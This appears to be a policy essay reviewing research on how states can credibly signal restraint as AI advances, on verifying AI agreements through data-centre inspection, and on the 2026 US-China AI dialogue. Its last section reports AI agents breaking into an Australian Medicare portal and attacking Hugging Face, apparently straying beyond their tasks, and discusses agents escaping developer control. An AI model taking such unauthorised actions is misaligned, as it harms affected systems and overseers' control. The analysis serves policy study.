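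States mobilise troops and maintain foreign bases to show that they would fight. A game in the paper's appendix illustrates why such spending cannot show that a state would hold back. Suppose state A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state B can attack first. The numbers here are invented. Each side would lose 20 in a war. If B waits and A uses its advantage, B loses 100. Dominating B would be worth 60 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. B does not know which kind of state A is.

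A might try to prove its restraint by paying a sunk cost. A restrained A would pay up to 20, the amount it would lose in a war. An aggressive A would pay up to 80, because it would avoid that loss and also gain 60 by dominating B. B would learn nothing from the payment, since an aggressive A would match any amount a restrained one was willing to pay, and installment costs fail for the same reason.

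Tying hands can work because A incurs the penalty only if it uses its advantage. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive A still gains 30 by dominating B. If the penalty is 60 or more, A no longer gains by dominating B, and B can safely wait without knowing what kind of government A has. A deposit of at least 60 would have the same effect.

### Why a promise may not last

The penalty for breaking a promise has to be large enough to restrain A after AI has made it far more powerful. If AI raises the value of dominating B from 60 to 600, a penalty of 60 is no longer much of a deterrent. Those who were supposed to impose the penalty may also be unable or unwilling to do so. Foreign governments could hardly punish a state that no longer needed them, and American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an enemy and won.

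Intentions can change too. A restrained president may lose the next election, or grow more ambitious as domination comes within reach. If p is the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive and uses its advantage, B loses 100p on average by waiting and 20 by attacking. B should wait only if p is no more than 20%. In general, the threshold is B's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated.

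This formula leaves out the penalty for breaking a promise. If A would lose more by breaking it than it could gain, A would keep the promise even after turning aggressive. Changing intentions are dangerous only when the penalty is too small, so the more basic problem is that the prize may outgrow any penalty the two sides agree on today.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about real rivals, who would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one and whether it would use that advantage to destroy them. Suppose B thinks the first has a 70% chance of being true, and that each of the others has a 70% chance if those before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 34%, and B attacks. Modest measures that halved only the last probability would reduce the overall chance to about 17%, and B would wait. But the same measures would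 not prevent an attack if B regarded domination as fifty times worse than war.

### Pledges, deposits and locked weapons

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose could start now. AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their systems to behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand earlier notice of covert operations and first strikes. Each would be weak on its own, and some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced that it would use AI-designed weapons only against an aggressor, other governments might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

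An AI that refused to help with conquest would be more convincing, but developers can't yet make one refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Even if a rival could examine every American model it knew about, it would still have to rule out a secret one.

A deposit avoids some of these difficulties. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The data centres that Plan A would put in Mongolia are a deposit of this kind. But a country strong enough to dominate the world might be strong enough to take its chips back, or rich enough to do without them. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit things that AI cannot produce more of, such as prized historical artefacts, but the threat of losing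 them would probably not deter a government bent on dominating its rivals.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to trust that nobody could remove the lock, and that the United States had few ordinary weapons left. Each side would also have a motive to fool the sensors that detect an attack, the owner to unlock its weapons and the enemy to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler to build, since it only has to track its own location. They concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

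### How much an inspector may see

Most of these measures would reassure a rival only if it could check them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that checking is the main obstacle to arms control. They find the usual explanation, that states fear the other side will cheat, inadequate because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting inspectors in. If inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would make a deal possible however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, a state that saw its rival start to arm would be no worse off than if there had never been a deal.

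But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has seen than keep the agreement.

An invented example shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 30 by arming secretly if it went undetected and lose 20 if its rival caught it. It will keep to a deal only if the chance of being caught is at least 60%. Spies and satellites alone provide a 20% chance. At that level, attacking the state would leave the rival 20 worse off than peace, but each ten percentage points of extra detection also teaches the rival enough to reduce that loss by 4. The rival would therefore do better by attacking once the chance of detection passed 70%, so a deal is possible only between 60% and 70%. If the rival learned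 twice as much from each step, it would do better by attacking above 45%, and no level of inspection would suit both sides.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. In 2002, American analysts had little direct evidence that the programmes were continuing, but they were not reassured, because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things. The United States invaded in 2003. The case is less clear-cut than Coe and Vaynman suggest, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and so did have something to hide.

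They find the same conflict in the years between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. But the great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspectors. Khrushchev's objection that Open Skies was an espionage plot also fits the pattern.

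Governments also disagree about how much certainty is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the early 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

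### Inspecting a data centre

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size in advance. Neither would have to slow down, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Large data centres are easy to find, but to check how they are used, inspectors might want to know how many chips they contain, how the chips are connected and what they are running. The inspectors could then also learn how quickly the host country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites serve the military and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work.

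Better technology does not necessarily help with inspection. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the same tools can improve both monitoring and espionage. An AI that is good at spotting a banned training run in records will also be good at extracting secrets from them, and a future AI could extract more from the same records. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears losing secrets shares less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access, and the government then has more to fear.

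He wants inspection systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected side see what they collect. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Devices on every data cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world would compute a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but no longer matches if anyone alters it. An inspector could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a special facility. The facility would check the data for violations while keeping the contents private. The operator could still run a secret project, but could not easily get the results out through the cables. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration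 device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

This could ease the vicious circle at data centres that inspectors know about, but it can't find hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that without deliberate concealment, outsiders could detect most sites equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. If a government tried to hide them, sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice. That range includes the cluster on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. The model is now far behind the best, but developers have since learned to get much more out of the same chips.

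Governments may try hard to evade an agreement, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that some would spend billions of dollars on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends combining many methods. For example, a data centre under water would be hard to find by satellite, but a whistleblower might report it, or its suppliers' records might reveal it. Tracking chips from the factory onwards could work even if a government spread its AI development over many small sites.

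Rivals could also do most of the checking themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run its own verification. As in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, neither could interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. Staff who leaked confidential information would face criminal penalties, which might deter someone who wanted to sell a laboratory's secrets. But a government is unlikely to prosecute its own inspectors for telling its spies what they saw.

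None of these methods would reveal a better training technique that needed no extra chips. Daley also notes that some models improve when given more computing power to answer a question, without a new training run. He defends a limit on training runs only as a source of early warning, and admits that the leader might not want to give that warning. A country that expects its lead to fade has reason to trade warnings with its rival, but one that expects to win permanently would be giving away part of its advantage.

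### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are a long way from inspecting each other's data centres. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing China Radio, reported that they had a constructive exchange about the technology's risks and that China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI.

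That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader had to give anything up to make the statement, and it included no way to check compliance. It was still fairly believable, because leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments use different terms for what the agreement covers. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reports that an American fact sheet of 25 September announced a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI in general, and a channel for superintelligence incidents. China's statement, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* summarises, uses "artificial intelligence" for both, although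 Beijing said it respected the American wording.

The two governments also count the meetings differently. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said the first session had already taken place during that month's trade talks, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American side described the talks due in November as the first. The difference is harmless here, but in a crisis the two governments would need to agree on what they had promised to report.

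Trump made clear that the agreement would not open American AI to China. He claimed a lead of at least a year and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Daley expects a confident leader to behave this way. Trump said he meant to keep the lead, but he did not promise to use it with restraint in the remarks CBS News quotes.

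An American mistake may have helped bring about the agreement. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about an incident that spring, during the US–Iran conflict. An American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. CNN published the story two days before He and Bessent met, but neither government has linked the two events.

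A hotline might not have helped much in that case. Asking about the cargo would have revealed that Washington was watching the ship, and Beijing would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. The senior analyst prevented the boarding by checking the American evidence.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries.

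Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent went further, saying the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

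The promise is also harder to believe than the one about nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. A commander who waits for human approval gives up some of that speed, and an enemy cannot tell whether he waited.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did.

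### When the intruder is an AI agent

The incident channel is meant to address a problem that has already arisen between friendly countries and companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An OpenAI agent also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

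As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the break-in. If the agent had entered a Chinese government database, investigators in Beijing might have found much the same traces whether American spies had sent it or it had gone astray during a routine task. An attacker could also claim that a deliberate break-in was an accident, the same problem that arose in Payne's simulated crises.

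Blaming OpenAI would do little to reassure China. Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. But Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Anyone who sees American AI companies this way might take a statement that a private company was responsible as an admission that the US government was.

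A claim that an intrusion was an accident is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion. Suppose Chinese investigators think that an intrusion is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. If they discover it themselves and complain, Washington will call it an accident either way, so the odds remain even. But suppose Washington would report an undiscovered intrusion after 60% of accidents and only 5% of attacks, since a report would give the operation away. An early report would then reduce the estimated chance that the intrusion was an attack from 50% to about 8%. An attacker who expected the victim to find the intrusion within hours might still report it first as an accident, or admit to one break-in to distract from another.

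Washington could also send the agent's records, showing which systems it entered, what it copied and what instructions it had. Chinese investigators could use their own logs to check what the agent did, but not why. If the attack had been deliberate, Washington could send accurate records of the agent's actions and falsify only the instructions. An accident would be more believable if the same agent had also broken into American systems, particularly if their owners had complained before China did. A spy agency could stage this, but only by attacking its own country's companies and risking exposure at home.

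Both sides would reveal sensitive information by using the channel. A useful warning has to identify the security flaw the agent exploited, which American spies may have been using themselves. It may also reveal what an unreleased model can do, and that its developer lost control of it. The recipient's answer may show whether it had noticed the intrusion, and therefore how good its defences are. A hostile government could report a minor break-in just to find that out.

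The two governments have not yet settled which incidents they must report. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster says the open questions include what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must report it and what information it must share, according to World Journal. Huxiu adds that Beijing does not want Washington to decide alone what counts as a serious threat to national security.

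A short, fixed deadline would make the channel much more credible. If each government had to report every serious intrusion within a day of learning about it, an unreported break-in would look much more like an attack than it would without a deadline. But a government can report only what it knows, and the company that runs an agent is usually the first to find out that it has escaped. If American companies took as long to inform Washington as Australia waited to hear about Medicare, Chinese investigators might find the intruder months before Washington could warn them.
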